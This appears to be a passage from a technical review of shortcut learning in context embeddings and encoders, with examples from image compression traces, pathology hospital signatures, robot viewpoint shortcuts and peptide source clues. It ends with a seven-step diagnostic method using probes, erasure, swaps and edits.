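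The networks also became more sensitive to resizing and camera make, although the planted correlation involved only JPEG settings. In a network trained on ordinary ImageNet, the traces became easier to read up to the third of five layer blocks and then faded. In networks trained with a strong planted correlation, they remained easy to read through the last block.

The same group then varied the natural correlation between camera settings and captions in three sets of 6.4 million web images. Networks trained on the most correlated set had the widest gaps and the worst recognition, but the probe results were less conclusive. Measuring how well a probe could read the camera settings from the embeddings was therefore a poor substitute for testing whether the networks used them. The recognition scores also need some caution, because the researchers strengthened the correlation by keeping only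 the 40 most frequent topics for each combination of camera settings, which may also have made the training images less varied.

Showing harm from natural correlations is harder. Adding blur, colour changes and greyscale pictures to training made a ResNet-50 less sensitive to the traces and raised its accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%, but training on greyscale pictures might help with sketches regardless of the traces. Sensitivity to the traces can even be useful. The networks with strong planted correlations were better at telling generated images from real ones, a task in which the traces are part of the signal.

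### Hospitals in the tissue

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue, which laboratories now scan into large images. Pathology foundation models are general encoders that learn from huge numbers of these images without needing a diagnosis for each. Laboratories differ in their stains, scanners and tissue preparation, so the vector a model produces for an image can reveal the medical centre as well as the disease.

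de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, audited ten such models on 2,000 small image patches. The patches came from five cancer types and five centres, with 100 patches for each of 20 available combinations. Besides training probes, the researchers found the 50 nearest neighbours of every patch among the vectors and calculated a robustness index:

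R = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre.

The table gives results for four of the models. The accuracies come from logistic regression, a simple linear classifier.

| Model | Cancer type identified | Centre identified | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 83.0% | 99.3% | 0.74 |
| Phikon | 82.9% | 98.7% | 0.84 |
| UNI | 71.3% | 95.6% | 0.88 |
| UNI2-h | 75.4% | 96.0% | 0.93 |

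Only one of the ten, Virchow2, had an index above 1, at 1.2. In this dataset, vectors organised by cancer type and unaffected by the centre would score about 4, although De Jong and colleagues write that the index would approach infinity. A quarter of a patch's neighbours would still share its centre by chance. Random vectors would score about 1, since an average patch shares its cancer type with 21% of the patches and its centre with 21%. An index near 1 can therefore mean that both signals are strong or that both are absent.

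De Jong and colleagues also suspect that high accuracy on cancer type may come from recognising the centre. That cannot explain much of the accuracy here, because the dataset is nearly balanced. Predicting cancer type from the centre alone could be right 25% of the time, no better than always guessing breast cancer. But recognising individual slides could raise accuracy on both cancer type and centre if patches from the same slide were in both the training and test data.

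Their evidence that the centre affects predictions comes from the mistakes of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a patch the most common cancer type among the patches most similar to it. All five centres supplied breast and colon cancer patches, so for these cancers a fifth of the neighbours that voted for the wrong type should come from the patch's own centre by chance. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. This shows that the centre affects a classifier that compares whole vectors, but a trained classifier could give less weight to the parts of the vector that reveal the centre.

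Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) report a larger audit in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*. They built a benchmark, PathoROB, from 28 biological classes and 34 centres, and tested 20 models. BIFOLD in Berlin, one of the institutes involved, reports that probes identified the hospital with 88 to 98% accuracy. It also describes a classifier that labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it had learned to associate the patch's hospital with healthy tissue.

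Models with a low robustness index also tended to generalise worse. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) quotes index values from 0.463 to 0.877 for the 20 models, evidently on a different scale from the earlier one. It also quotes a correlation of 0.692 between robustness and the amount of training data. Several of the researchers work for Aignostics, a company that cites PathoROB scores to present its own model as robust, so independent replication would be valuable.

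Other evidence shows that embeddings can reveal which hospital a slide came from without doing much harm to a model's performance. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven AI models on soft-tissue tumours under controlled changes of stain and scanner. UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN were encouragingly robust, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. But hospitals also differ in surgery and tissue preparation, so passing this test does not guarantee that a model will work in a new hospital.

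Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) tested all three claims on chest X-rays in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*. They measured performance with the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. Their networks identified a patient's sex from the X-ray with an AUC of 0.96, and age with at least 0.90. The researchers then selected training data in which patients of 63 and over were disproportionately likely to have heart failure. An ordinary network trained on this data diagnosed heart failure with an AUC of only 0.66 on test patients without this link.

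For comparison, they trained a network to detect pneumonia on data without the skew, froze all but its last layer, and retrained that layer on the skewed heart-failure data. This network scored 0.84. The intervals around the two scores (0.54 to 0.77 and 0.73 to 0.92) overlap slightly, and part of the gain may come from the extra pneumonia labels. Still, the experiment links an attribute that can be read from the embedding to the model's use of it, and that use to a loss of accuracy.

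### Robots that follow the camera angle

Robotics groups pool recordings from many laboratories to train general-purpose policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The largest open collection, Open X-Embodiment, has over a million episodes. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a simulator to test three policies trained on this collection. When instructed to put a spoon on a towel, all three tried to pick up a can of Coke. The spoon task appears in one sub-dataset, and the Coke task only in another.

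Xing and colleagues then examined 27 of the sub-datasets. They turned the first image of each episode into a feature vector with two general encoders, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and measured diversity as

S = 1 / average of exp(−t‖u − v‖²),

where u and v are the vectors of two episodes from the same sub-dataset and t sets how close two vectors must be to count as similar. S is low when the episodes look alike. Every sub-dataset was far less diverse than ordinary image collections, and in a two-dimensional plot the sub-datasets hardly overlapped. A policy can therefore tell the source from a single image.

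Their theory explains why this structure encourages shortcuts. Let u now be the task and v the camera viewpoint, and suppose two equally large sub-datasets share neither tasks nor viewpoints. If u and v are independent within each sub-dataset, their normalised mutual information over the pooled data is

Ī = 4 / (C + 4),

where C is the sum of the entropies of u and v within the two sub-datasets. With one task and one viewpoint in each, C = 0 and Ī = 1, so the viewpoint determines the task. With four equally likely tasks and viewpoints in each, C = 8 bits and Ī = 1/3.

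Diversity does not remove the clue, because in both cases the viewpoint reveals which of the two sub-datasets the episode belongs to. But with four tasks per sub-dataset, knowing the sub-dataset is no longer enough to determine what to do, so the policy also has to use the objects or the instruction.

Xing and colleagues also state an upper bound on Ī that falls to zero when the sub-datasets cover the same tasks and viewpoints. This overlap is enough only if the frequencies match too. The slot machines are a counterexample to the bound, with the result as u and the lever as v. Both levers and both results occur in both records, yet the lever and the result share 0.075 bits of information in the pooled data.

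The controlled experiments used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Each of two sub-datasets paired one range of viewpoints with one set of object positions, and the test swapped the pairings. Widening the viewpoint ranges and reducing the distance between the ranges weakened the shortcut in all three policies tested, including π₀, which had already been trained on large robot datasets. More object positions helped the two policies that receive instructions, but not Diffusion Policy, which uses only images.

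Extra variety can also reduce performance. When the researchers raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, the success rate of MiniVLA, one of the policies, fell to zero on the swapped combinations because the camera viewpoint had become a more precise clue to the task.

On a real robot arm, they fine-tuned π₀ with one object and instruction from one viewpoint and a different object and instruction from another. They then tested each instruction from the other viewpoint, and people scored how much the robot followed the viewpoint instead of the instruction.

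| Training data | Shortcut score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, each from one viewpoint | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
| With generated images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The third object linked the sub-datasets, much as shared liver tissue linked the data from the two cell laboratories. Adding it also gave the robot more demonstrations, and the comparison had no control with as many extra demonstrations from one viewpoint each. The generated images are better evidence on this point because they add no new behaviour. In another test, digitally swapping objects between scenes lowered the real robot's shortcut score from 0.8 to about 0.25.

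These experiments show that policies used the cues Xing and colleagues planted and that doing so hurt their performance. Policies trained on the full collection also failed in the spoon test, which fits the same explanation, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not identify which cues those policies follow. They also did not test augmentation on the full collection.

### A prompt for every dataset

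Some robot models are given the data source explicitly. X-VLA, a "soft-prompted transformer" listed in *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models for Embodied AI* (2024), learns a separate soft prompt for each data source. A soft prompt is a set of learned numbers that a transformer receives along with its ordinary input. These prompts are context embeddings in the full sense, unlike the image encoders' vectors.

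These prompts resemble the table that gave each river its own row. Each prompt identifies its dataset by design, so there is little point in testing whether the source can be read from it. It is less clear whether a prompt describes the robot. If a laboratory recorded all its data with one arm, one set of cameras and one team of operators, its prompt can mix information about all three. When each dataset also has its own tasks, the prompt gives the policy a clue to the task, as the viewpoint did for Xing's robot.

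A new robot has no prompt, so engineers have to fit one to its demonstrations. Good performance afterwards shows that the model can adapt, but the new data may have supplied whatever the old prompts lacked. A stricter test would run the new robot with the unchanged prompt of a similar robot, and then with the prompt of a very different one. If the similar robot's prompt worked clearly better, the prompts would have to contain something about the robots that carries over to new ones.

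Separate output layers have a similar limitation. *X-DiffVLA* (2026) notes that existing designs typically need a newly fine-tuned output layer for a robot with a different body, and proposes a shared one instead.

### Peptides, and what happens when one removes the source

The immune system's T cells respond to some short protein fragments, called peptides, and ignore others. Predicting which peptides they respond to would help researchers design cancer vaccines. In *Transfer Learning for T-Cell Response Prediction*, Stadelmaier, Malone and Eggeling (2024) trained a transformer on 35,611 peptides from viruses, bacteria, humans and other sources. Most of the tested peptides from one herpesvirus had produced a response and most from vaccinia virus had not, so a network can score well by recognising the virus.

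The sequence offers a second clue. Cells display peptides on MHC molecules, which come in many genetic variants, or alleles. Each allele tends to bind peptides with certain amino acids at certain positions, and the share of positive results differs between alleles.

Such clues inflate the AUC. Suppose that a dataset has equal numbers of peptides from viruses A and B, and that 80% of those from A and 20% of those from B are positive. A model that only recognises the virus ranks every peptide from A above every peptide from B. Its AUC is 0.80 overall but 0.5 within either virus.

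Stadelmaier and colleagues therefore compared peptides only with others from the same source, the same allele or both, without changing the inputs or the trained model. Adjusting for source or allele alone lowered the AUC by 0.06, and adjusting for both lowered it by a further 0.07. The model also gave positive peptides from the herpesvirus higher scores than those from vaccinia, as one would expect if it used the source.

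The main harm is an inflated test score. Someone choosing peptides for a vaccine against one virus needs to rank that virus's peptides, and the source clue can't help with that. The researchers kept clusters of similar peptides together when they split the data, but the same sources appeared in training and testing, so this was a known-source test.

They then tried to remove the source from the peptide vectors by *adversarial training*. A second network tries to name the source from the vector, and the main model trains on

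L = L_task − λ L_source.

L_task is the error in predicting the T-cell response, L_source is the second network's error, and λ sets the balance between them. Because of the minus sign, the main model's loss falls when its vectors make the second network fail. With λ = 10, adjusting for the source hardly changed the AUC, so the model had largely stopped using that clue and its test score was less inflated by it. But the model was no better at predicting T-cell responses, since its AUC after adjustment for both source and allele was slightly lower than the ordinary model's.

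Removing all information about the source forces errors whenever sources really differ in their share of positives. If the vectors contain no trace of the virus, the scores for A and B must have the same distribution. At any threshold, the model then labels the same share of peptides positive for both viruses, although the true shares are 80% and 20%. At least 30% of its predictions must be wrong, however well the vectors capture the biology.

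The ranking within each virus could still be perfect, but B's rare positives would score higher on average than A's common ones. Stadelmaier and colleagues saw this kind of overcorrection after adversarial training, when positive peptides from vaccinia scored higher than those from the herpesvirus.

Training one model on all sources and then fine-tuning a separate copy for each of the most common ones worked better. This raised the AUC in all ten combinations of source and MHC class tested. On human peptides, the fine-tuned model still reached only 0.615 and 0.68 for the two classes. The approach also needs labelled peptides from each source, so it offers no specialised model for a new virus.

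Adversarial removal of camera traces did not face the same conflict. Stojnić and colleagues added a linear layer to pretrained encoders, including CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, and trained it to prevent a classifier from detecting the JPEG setting while keeping the vectors close to the originals. The encoders became less sensitive to compression and other traces, and recognised ordinary pictures as well as before or slightly better. Accuracy on altered pictures and sketches often rose, with the largest gains for the encoders that had been most sensitive, though it sometimes fell for DINOv2.

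The researchers could recompress any picture with any setting, so the setting carried no information about the content and could be removed without losing anything useful. A peptide's source virus can't be varied this way, because switching it from herpesvirus to vaccinia means changing the peptide. Removing information about the virus might therefore also remove useful information about the peptide.

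Hospital signatures fall between these cases because a laboratory can scan the same slide on several machines but cannot repeat the surgery. Kömen and colleagues corrected the colours of the images and the hospital differences in the vectors, which reduced hospital-driven errors but did not eliminate them. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small add-on with strongly altered images and found fewer signs of dataset-specific information. They say only that such features may be more robust across domains, and finding fewer of these signs cannot support a stronger claim.

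## Diagnostics: which test reveals which failure

A context embedding can fail by encoding the identity of its source, by encoding how the data were collected, or by having no effect on the prediction. Seven steps together can usually distinguish these three failures, though no single test can. The early steps only compare scores, and the later ones change or inspect the embedding.

### Step 1: hold out whole sources

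Comparing the model's scores on known and new sources shows whether it works beyond its training sources. If the model relies on a shortcut, it should score clearly lower on the new sources.

The drop in performance on new sources can mislead because those sources may just be harder to predict, as they were for the physics-based river model. The held-out set should include some sources with familiar sampling and some with different sampling, so that researchers can compare the drops for the two groups.

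### Step 2: remove the context

To measure how much the context contributes, compare the model with one that has the same design and training data but no context. If the context vector only identifies its source, it will improve the score on known sources but not on new ones. If the context improves the score on neither, the model may not be using it.

This step requires retraining. Setting the vector to zero in the finished model is quicker, but the network may never have received a zero vector in training. A large error would then show only that the network handles an unfamiliar input badly.

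### Step 3: replace the context with random labels

As in the river and groundwater studies, researchers retrain the model with random vectors in place of the real ones to see how well it performs when the vectors only identify the source. An encoder normally computes a new vector for each sample, so for this test all samples from the same source must share one random vector.

If the real vectors only identify the sources, random vectors should do about as well on known sources. However, random vectors also did about as well as the German wells' time-series features, which were useful. Repeating the test with several random draws helps because a single draw may happen to place similar sources close together.

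### An invented example

The scores below are invented. They show how the first three steps work together, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| | Known sources | New sources |
|---|---|---|
| Real context | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Random labels | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| No context | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The real context gains 0.10 on known sources and 0.05 on new ones, so half the gain transfers. Random labels gain 0.09 on known sources, nine tenths of the real context's gain there.

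Random labels reproduce nine tenths of the gain on known sources, so an embedding that only named the source would be enough for most of that gain. This test alone can't show that the trained embedding is only a name, because the model may have reached the same score by other means. The gain of 0.05 on new sources shows that the embedding is more than a name.

A name and a description can each supply the same improvement on a known source, so the half alone doesn't show that half of the known-source gain comes from description and half from naming. The two shares add up to 140%, so they cannot be separate parts of the same gain. The missing half may come from naming, which the random labels show could account for it, or from a real relationship that the model learned too roughly from too few sources.

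Two other comparisons in the table can be misleading. The context does not account for all of the 0.11 drop from 0.80 to 0.69, because the model without context also loses 0.06. The lead of 0.07 over random labels on new sources overstates the value of the real context, because random labels do 0.02 worse there than no context.

The 0.05 gain could come from transferable structure or from an artefact that the new sources share with the old ones, and these scores can't distinguish the two. Suppose the researchers collect the new sources' contexts again with a different instrument, and the score falls from 0.69 to 0.63. The model without context stays at 0.64 because it never used those samples. Either the whole gain depended on the original instrument, or the new instrument supplied too little information. If the score fell only to 0.68, most of the gain would remain.

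### Step 4: swap contexts between sources

In this test, the trained model forecasts river B from B's weather and river A's vector. If the forecasts are the same as with B's own vector, the model ignores the vector. A change shows that the model uses the vector, but not whether the vector describes the river's properties or only identifies the river.

Swapping vectors between *new* sources is more informative. If each vector describes its own source, the wrong vector should make the forecasts worse on average. If the vectors are arbitrary names, swapping them should do little harm. If the vectors describe the sampling, swaps should affect the forecasts mostly when the sources have different instruments.

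A swap test can mislead, depending on which rivers are paired. Swapping the embeddings of two nearly identical rivers may have little effect, even if the embeddings describe them perfectly. Pairing an alpine river's embedding with desert weather gives the network a combination it has never received, and the error may come from that unfamiliarity.

### Step 5: recollect the context from the same task

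A second sample from the same task, gathered by a different collector or instrument, tests whether the vector depends on the task or on how the data was collected. With a shortcut of the second kind, the score falls and the vector moves, sometimes further than it would between two different tasks. The robot experiments ran this test by swapping collectors, and it has the same weakness here, since the new sample may contain too little information about the task.

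A direct calculation can check whether a new sample contains enough information to identify its source. For the slot machines, researchers can count the coins in the sample. If the count identifies the machine but the encoder does not, the sample was good enough and the problem is in the encoder. For a river, where no second collector exists, researchers can use another satellite's rainfall estimates or drop every second reading, but this tests only the change they make.

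### Step 6: probe for the source

A probe tests whether the source, the instrument or the collector can be predicted from the embedding. We would expect high accuracy if the embedding encodes either a name or a description of the sampling. But a good description of rivers also differs from river to river, so a probe can identify the river from that too. Probing for something that many sources share, such as the agency that runs the gauges, is more informative.

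A probe may also learn the answer by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed the word vectors of ELMo, a language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. They also trained the same kind of probe on a *control task*, where each distinct word had a random part of speech that stayed the same in every sentence. The probe's *selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

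| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes do about equally well on the real labels, but the neural network does almost as well on random ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that the vectors encode grammar. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the usual way to limit a probe, did not reliably help.

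Accuracy and selectivity can also rank two representations differently. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Probe accuracy alone is therefore a risky way to decide which of two encoders holds more information about the source.

For river embeddings, the control would assign each river a random agency, the same one for all of that river's samples. If the probe predicts the random agencies on later samples as accurately as the real ones, it is recognising rivers. A stricter test uses rivers that the probe has not been fitted on, where it cannot predict random agencies and can predict real ones only from something an agency's rivers have in common.

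*Chain-of-thought* states, the internal activity of a language model as it writes out its reasoning, pose a similar problem. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying such a state into another run leads to the right answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well using only the position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 of the main probes beat the shuffled control. The equivalent control for rivers would shuffle the agencies among rivers in similar landscapes, to test whether the probe detects anything about the agency beyond the landscape.

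*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks as unnatural because giving each word a random label rewards memorising, whereas a real word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe scored 74.48% on random parts of speech. That score would make it the least selective probe tested, but the paper's other evidence suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that vectors cannot contain the information a random task requires.

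That objection matters for context embeddings because even a simple probe can learn any random assignment of labels to sources from a vector that identifies the source. A high control score may then reflect a property of the embedding, where Hewitt and Liang would see a fault in the probe. Control tasks remain standard, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for inspecting networks, presents them as the baseline.

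### Readable information may be unused

Even a selective probe cannot show that the model uses the information the probe detects. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Yet a probe predicted the tense of other sentences from one network's vectors with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was 82.9% for a network trained on the same number of pairs without this restriction.

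Much of the information the probe detected came from the pretrained word vectors at the input. When Ravichander and colleagues initialized the same design with random word vectors, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. A context encoder built on a general image model could likewise carry camera traces to its output even if they don't improve the forecast.

### Erasing a direction to test use

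To test use, researchers can remove the readable information from the vector and see whether the predictions change. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced, does this by repetition. It fits a linear classifier with weights w to predict the unwanted property, and then removes the part of each vector x that the classifier used:

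x ← x − (w·x / ‖w‖²) w.

A new classifier may find the property in another direction, so the procedure repeats until linear classifiers fail. On word vectors, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network still predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy, so linear erasure does not remove everything that a nonlinear predictor could use.

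The repetition also damages other information. *LEACE* (2023) offers a single calculation, based on a theorem: no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess exactly when all groups have the same average vector. For two groups whose averages differ by δ, the method replaces x with

x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ],

where μ is the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix of the vectors. This makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible, in the sense of mean squared distance. To erase parts of speech from BERT, another language model, INLP removed 360 directions and LEACE removed 17.

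Removing anything from a network tends to harm it, so the test needs a control that erases an equal number of random directions. In the language model LLaMA 7B, the prediction loss was 0.69 bits per byte of text and stayed there when the researchers erased random directions at every layer. It rose to 1.73 when they erased part-of-speech information with LEACE, which is good evidence that the model uses this information. An older method, SAL, raised the loss to 3.24. *LEACE* attributes the difference to collateral damage, so with SAL alone the researchers would have overestimated how much the model relies on this information.

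*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about INLP. After one targeted projection had removed gender, adding random projections had much the same effect as INLP's extra rounds, so those rounds were probably not removing subtler traces of gender.

A harder problem arises when the artefact and the task are correlated. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, study chest X-rays in which the task is to detect a collapsed lung and the unwanted property is a chest tube. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without one. Suppose a linear score depends only on the diagnosis, and averages a for a collapsed lung and b otherwise. Its average is then

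0.88a + 0.12b with a tube, and 0.11a + 0.89b without.

The difference is 0.77(a − b). LEACE forces this difference to zero, so a must equal b, and the score no longer detects the disease. A score that still detects the disease after erasure must depend on the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. An auditor who saw the accuracy fall might wrongly conclude that the model had relied on the tube.

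He and colleagues propose making the averages equal within each diagnosis instead. They report that this recovers most of the accuracy a linear model loses with LEACE, and that the tube remains about as hard to detect within each diagnosis as after LEACE.

The correlation between diagnosis and tube also affects ordinary probes. Diagnosis alone predicts whether an image shows a tube with an AUC of 0.885, so a tube probe with that score may be detecting only the disease. Probing within each diagnosis avoids this problem. If a linear probe fails on the data used to fit LEACE, that is not evidence that the tube information is gone, because LEACE guarantees that result.

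Erasure also has a limit specific to context embeddings. If each river has only one vector, equalizing the rivers' average vectors makes all the vectors identical, which amounts to removing the context. Researchers can usefully erase the agency or the instrument, which several rivers share. They can usefully erase the river's identity only if the encoder produces several different vectors for each river.

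### When task and shortcut point the same way

Erasure requires a separate intervention for each suspected artefact. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, a study from a student workshop at the ACL conference, tried a cheaper warning sign. One linear probe learns to read the task label and another to read the shortcut. If their weights are w_c and w_s, the overlap is

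|w_c · w_s| / (‖w_c‖ ‖w_s‖),

which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for parallel ones. Singh's idea is that a shortcut does harm when its direction lines up with the task's.

Singh fine-tuned two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, to tell positive from negative film reviews. In one version, negative reviews appeared in capitals and positive ones in lower case. When this held for 99% of the training examples, Llama's accuracy on clean text was 49.0%, no better than guessing, down from 93.2% without the shortcut. Gemma's fell from 91.8% to 60.2%. The overlap in the deeper layers was high in both models.

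A second shortcut put "Speaker 1:" before positive reviews and "Speaker 2:" before negative ones. A third used a natural pattern in MultiNLI, where sentences that share many words tend to agree in meaning. Singh then added a term to the training loss that penalizes the overlap. The table gives clean accuracy at a 99% shortcut ratio, without and with the penalty.

| Shortcut | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
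| Capital letters | 69.6 → 79.6 | 61.2 → 71.2 |
| Shared words | 80.2 → 90.2 | 81.3 → 91.3 |
| Speaker prefix | 86.0 → 85.8 | 88.2 → 88.0 |

Llama starts at 69.6% here instead of 49.0%, probably because these runs used 10,000 training examples and the earlier ones used 2,000. The penalty did not help the speaker prefix, whose overlap with the task was already below 0.01. Singh concludes that the overlap shows when a repair is worth trying.

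That is plausible for this repair, which can hardly help where there is no overlap to reduce. The overlap is less convincing as a measure of harm, because a classifier can add two perpendicular directions and so rely on both. Llama with the speaker prefix still scored 14.0 points lower on clean text than on text with the shortcut, nearly the same gap as the 15.0 points for shared words. In the runs with less data, the prefix lowered Llama's score by 30 points, about twice as much as shared words did.

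All four successful repairs also gained exactly 10.0 points, which is odd for separate training runs, so the result needs replication. For now, high overlap is a reason to investigate, but an investigation shouldn't stop just because overlap is low.

### Step 7: edit one real property

In the last step, researchers change one property of the source and leave the rest alone, as Heudorfer and colleagues did when they halved the forest value for 63 river basins. The test is whether the prediction moves in the direction that physics or field experiments suggest. It should move in no consistent direction if the vector only names the source, and should not move at all if the model ignores the vector. If a learned vector has no entry for forest, researchers have to edit the encoder's input instead.

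An edit can change more than its author intended. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses automatic edits to pictures, such as replacing a background, in which the software sometimes also alters the object. Alavi recommends having people check a random sample of the edits and comparing each edit with a *placebo* of the same kind, such as swapping one water background for another. For a river forecast, a placebo might change the gauge's identification number. If the forecast changes as much as it does when the edit removes half the forest, we can conclude little from the forest result.

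One shortcut can also mask another. In a simple linear model, suppose the real property adds 3 to the score for the right answer and two shortcuts add 2 each. Reversing one shortcut leaves 3 + 2 − 2 = 3, so the answer stays right. Reversing both leaves 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, which makes it wrong. An auditor who tried one edit at a time and watched only for wrong answers would miss both shortcuts. It is better to record how much the output changes, since either edit alone lowers the score by 4, from 7 to 3.

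### Count sources, not records

Ten rivers with ten years of daily data provide over 36,000 records but only ten examples of what happens on a new river. Suppose the benefit of the context varies between sources with standard deviation τ, and each of k sources has m independent records with noise σ. The standard error of the average benefit is then

√(τ²/k + σ²/(km)).

Longer records shrink only the second term. In the invented example, the gain on new sources is 0.05. If τ = 0.10 and noise is negligible, the 95% interval with ten new sources is about −0.02 to 0.12, so the context may not help at all. Using forty new sources narrows the interval to about 0.02 to 0.08.

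The river study by Heudorfer and colleagues shows how much a p-value depends on the number of scores compared. They compared distributions of scores with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative curves. A gap of 0.047 between their model and the published benchmark gave p = 0.599, which is no evidence of a difference. A gap of 0.048 between the version with descriptors and the version with weather summaries gave p = 2.3 × 10⁻⁵³.

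These p-values are compatible only if the tests used different sample sizes. The first is consistent with a sample of 531 rivers, and the second with 53,100 scores, the total from the 100 resampled scores the researchers calculated for each river. Resampling adds no rivers, and with a sample size of 531 the second p-value would be about 0.57. Another comparison of the same two versions, with a gap of 0.104, would remain significant, with a p-value of about 0.006. Since both versions forecast the same rivers, a paired test of their difference on each river would suit the data better than either test.

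Related sources cause a different error. Two gauges on the same river record almost the same flow. If one is in the training data and the other in the test data, an encoder that only recognises known rivers can give the "new" gauge its neighbour's vector and forecast well. The split should keep related sources on the same side, as He and colleagues do with all images of a patient. For rivers, that may mean holding out whole river systems, and the sample size is then the number of systems.

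Researchers usually train several versions of a model and keep the one with the best validation score. If the validation data come from known sources, this favours models that rely on shortcuts. In the invented example, researchers would choose random labels (0.79) over no context (0.70), although random labels do worse on new sources. More data from the same sources would not correct this choice.

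Researchers should divide the sources into three groups, one for training, one for choosing the model and one for the final test. The second group should include sampling patterns absent from the training group, or they may still choose an embedding that describes the instruments. If there are few sources, researchers can rotate the groups, as long as they never test a model on a source they used to choose it.

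### Matching the tests to the failures

The table shows the expected result when only one failure is present. Real embeddings often mix description, naming and artefacts, so their results will usually be less clear-cut.

| Test | The vector names its source | The vector describes the sampling | The model ignores the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hold out whole sources | Score falls on new sources | Score falls where the sampling differs | Inconclusive |
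| 2. Remove the context | Score falls on known sources only | Score also falls on new sources with familiar sampling | No change |
| 3. Use random labels | Same score on known sources | Lower score on new sources with familiar sampling | No change |
| 4. Swap contexts | Forecasts change, but new sources lose little accuracy | Accuracy falls mainly between sources with different sampling | No change |
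| 5. Recollect the context | Inconclusive | Vector moves and score falls | Score stays the same |
| 6. Probe for the source | Source is readable | Instrument or collector is readable, even for new sources | Inconclusive |
| 6, continued. Erase what the probe reads | Same as removing the context, if each source has one vector | Forecasts change more than after erasing random directions | No change |
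| 7. Edit one real property | No consistent direction | No consistent direction, but a response to edits of the artefact | No response |
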